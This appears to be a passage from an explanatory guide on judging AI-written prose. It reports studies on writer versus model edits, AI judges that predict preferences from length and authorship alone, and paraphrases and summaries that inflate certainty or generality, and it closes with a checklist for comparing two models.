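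Of all the edits, 74% replaced text, 18% mainly deleted it and 8% mainly added it. Software classed 70% of the edits that weren't deletions, or about 56% of all edits, as preserving the meaning. The researchers say the boundary is fuzzy, but some edits clearly changed the content. One writer replaced "a brief reprieve from the unsaid words that floated between them" with "time to think of what to say", then added that the character hadn't told the others her boyfriend was black. The addition explains the silence, which rewording the original phrase couldn't have done.

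Twelve of the writers then ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs: the unedited one, one edited by a writer, and one edited by a model using examples of the writers' edits. They did not know how the versions differed, and none saw a paragraph they had edited. They ranked the writer-edited version first 65% of the time and the unedited one last 60% of the time.

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) trained models on those edits and had them produce 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts. A reward model, also trained on the writers' work, picked the best version of each draft. Nine professional writers ranked that version against the draft and another edit, chosen at random from those the reward model preferred to the draft. The table gives the average ranks, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

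| Study | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can AI writing be salvaged?* | Edited by a writer, 1.50 | Edited by a model, 1.99 | Unedited, 2.51 |
| *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* | Best model edit, 1.58 | Random model edit, 2.09 | Unedited, 2.26 |

Models could repair some of what the writers disliked, and a fault that the same model can edit out isn't a fixed limit on its ability. Randomly chosen edits were only slightly better than the drafts, so much of the improvement came from choosing well among many attempts. All the judges were trained writers, and general readers may care less about these faults.

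The models were worst at adding missing detail. One draft said that a woman's irritation at a noise had turned into "a strange, disconnected calm". A writer added that the noise meant she wasn't the only one awake, while the model added that the thumping was "almost hypnotic", which gives the reader no new idea. The earlier study also warns that AI editing can introduce factual errors, a risk it didn't measure because most of the paragraphs were fiction.

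The later study also varied how much content the prompts contained. With prompts of about 30 words, a retrained reward model gave the models median scores between 4.8 and 6.6 out of 10. With detailed prompts of 150 to 200 words, the newest models of the time reached about 7.0, but trained writers working from the same details scored 8.6. This suggests that the models lacked both material and skill with prose. However, the researchers had trained the reward model to give published work by trained writers 7.5 and work by award-winning authors 10, so its scores partly reflect that choice.

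### Can a judge pass on style alone?

People often use AI judges for these comparisons, and a judge can agree with human choices without checking any content. *A Shortcut Audit of Emotion-Description Preference Evaluation* (Jiabing Yang and colleagues, July 2026) demonstrated this with a benchmark called EmoPrefer. People watched a video, read two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in it, and chose the more accurate one. The benchmark scores AI judges on how well they predict those choices.

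The researchers built a simple predictor that used only the length of each video description and which AI system had written it. On 1,625 pairs, it scored 65.8 out of 100, where guessing gives about 50. A judge trained with video frames and sound scored 66.8.

Nobody told the trained judges which system had written each description, but the style was enough to identify it. Using only the words, a basic classifier picked the correct system out of seven 99.5% of the time. The systems' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%, so always choosing the system with the higher win rate matched people's choices in 66% of pairs. When people had preferred the system with the lower win rate, the trained judges still chose the other one 63% to 80% of the time.

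This shows that a judge could get this score without comparing either description with the video. But people didn't necessarily choose by style, since a system might win often because its descriptions are accurate. When the researchers trained a text judge to ignore length and which system usually wins, its score fell to about chance, though that training may also have removed real signs of quality.

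They recommend balancing the pairs so that each system wins as often as it loses against each rival, matching the lengths, and having several people judge each pair. They also recommend reporting results separately for pairs in which the usual loser won. Anyone who uses an AI judge to compare prose could add a control that withholds the material needed to check the answers. If the judge does just as well without it, the test isn't measuring accuracy.

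### Where style and content can't be parted

Even a rewrite that looks faithful can change how certain a text sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase sentences about scientific findings, and between 38% and 64% of the paraphrases differed from the original in how much certainty they expressed. Across the study's scientific and medical tasks, most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. One radiology report gave a lung disease as a possible explanation for what the scan showed, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation.

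When the models were told to preserve meaning and certainty and to add nothing unsupported, the average share of altered paraphrases fell from 51% to 40%. The AI judge that made these comparisons matched the average human view better than a typical individual did, but the individuals agreed only weakly with one another.

Rewriting a text twice, as Reber and colleagues recommend, may not cancel this kind of change. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, the share with increased certainty rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. People can compare the versions by hand, but they may not agree. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators agreed that rewriting seldom changed a claim's meaning but disagreed about which claims had changed.

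Emphasis can change while every fact stays the same. "The roof is sound, but the wiring is dangerous" warns a house buyer, whereas "The wiring is dangerous, but the roof is sound" reassures them.

A strict length limit eventually forces a writer to cut content as well as padding, and the details that qualify a claim are easy to lose. Shortening "the exercise reduced back pain in 40 office workers" to "the exercise reduces back pain" saves only a few words but turns a finding about 40 people into a claim about people in general. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original texts. In a direct comparison with human-written summaries, the AI summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation.

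People read fiction partly for the wording. A joke can fail when paraphrased accurately, and a narrator's odd phrasing may show the reader that the narrator is lying. Wording also matters in condolences. "I'm so sorry about your dad. He taught me to skate" and "Please accept my condolences on the death of your father, who taught me to skate" report the same loss and memory, but the second may hurt a close friend. Someone who objects to its tone is also saying that it fails to comfort.

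Instructions fail if people can't follow them. A single 150-word sentence might correctly describe every step of assembling a cot, yet a parent following it might still attach the side rail upside down. Giving that sentence and a clearer version to different people, and counting how many assemble the cot correctly, is a better test than asking for opinions. If people make fewer mistakes with the clearer version, the objection to the sentence's style was also an objection to how well it works as instructions.

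### A checklist for comparing two models

1. Before reading any answers, write down what the task requires and which faults would matter.
2. Give both models the same requests from real work, including several with known answers, and ask each for the style you want.
3. Have someone else hide the models' names and shuffle the answers.
4. List the claims, including order and cause, and check them without the prose. Then look for anything the question asked for that the answer left out.
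5. Record accuracy, usefulness and style separately.
6. If you dislike the style of an accurate answer, have it rewritten and check that the claims and their certainty haven't changed. Count the time this takes as a cost of using that model.
7. For instructions, code or anything else that people will use, test whether it works.
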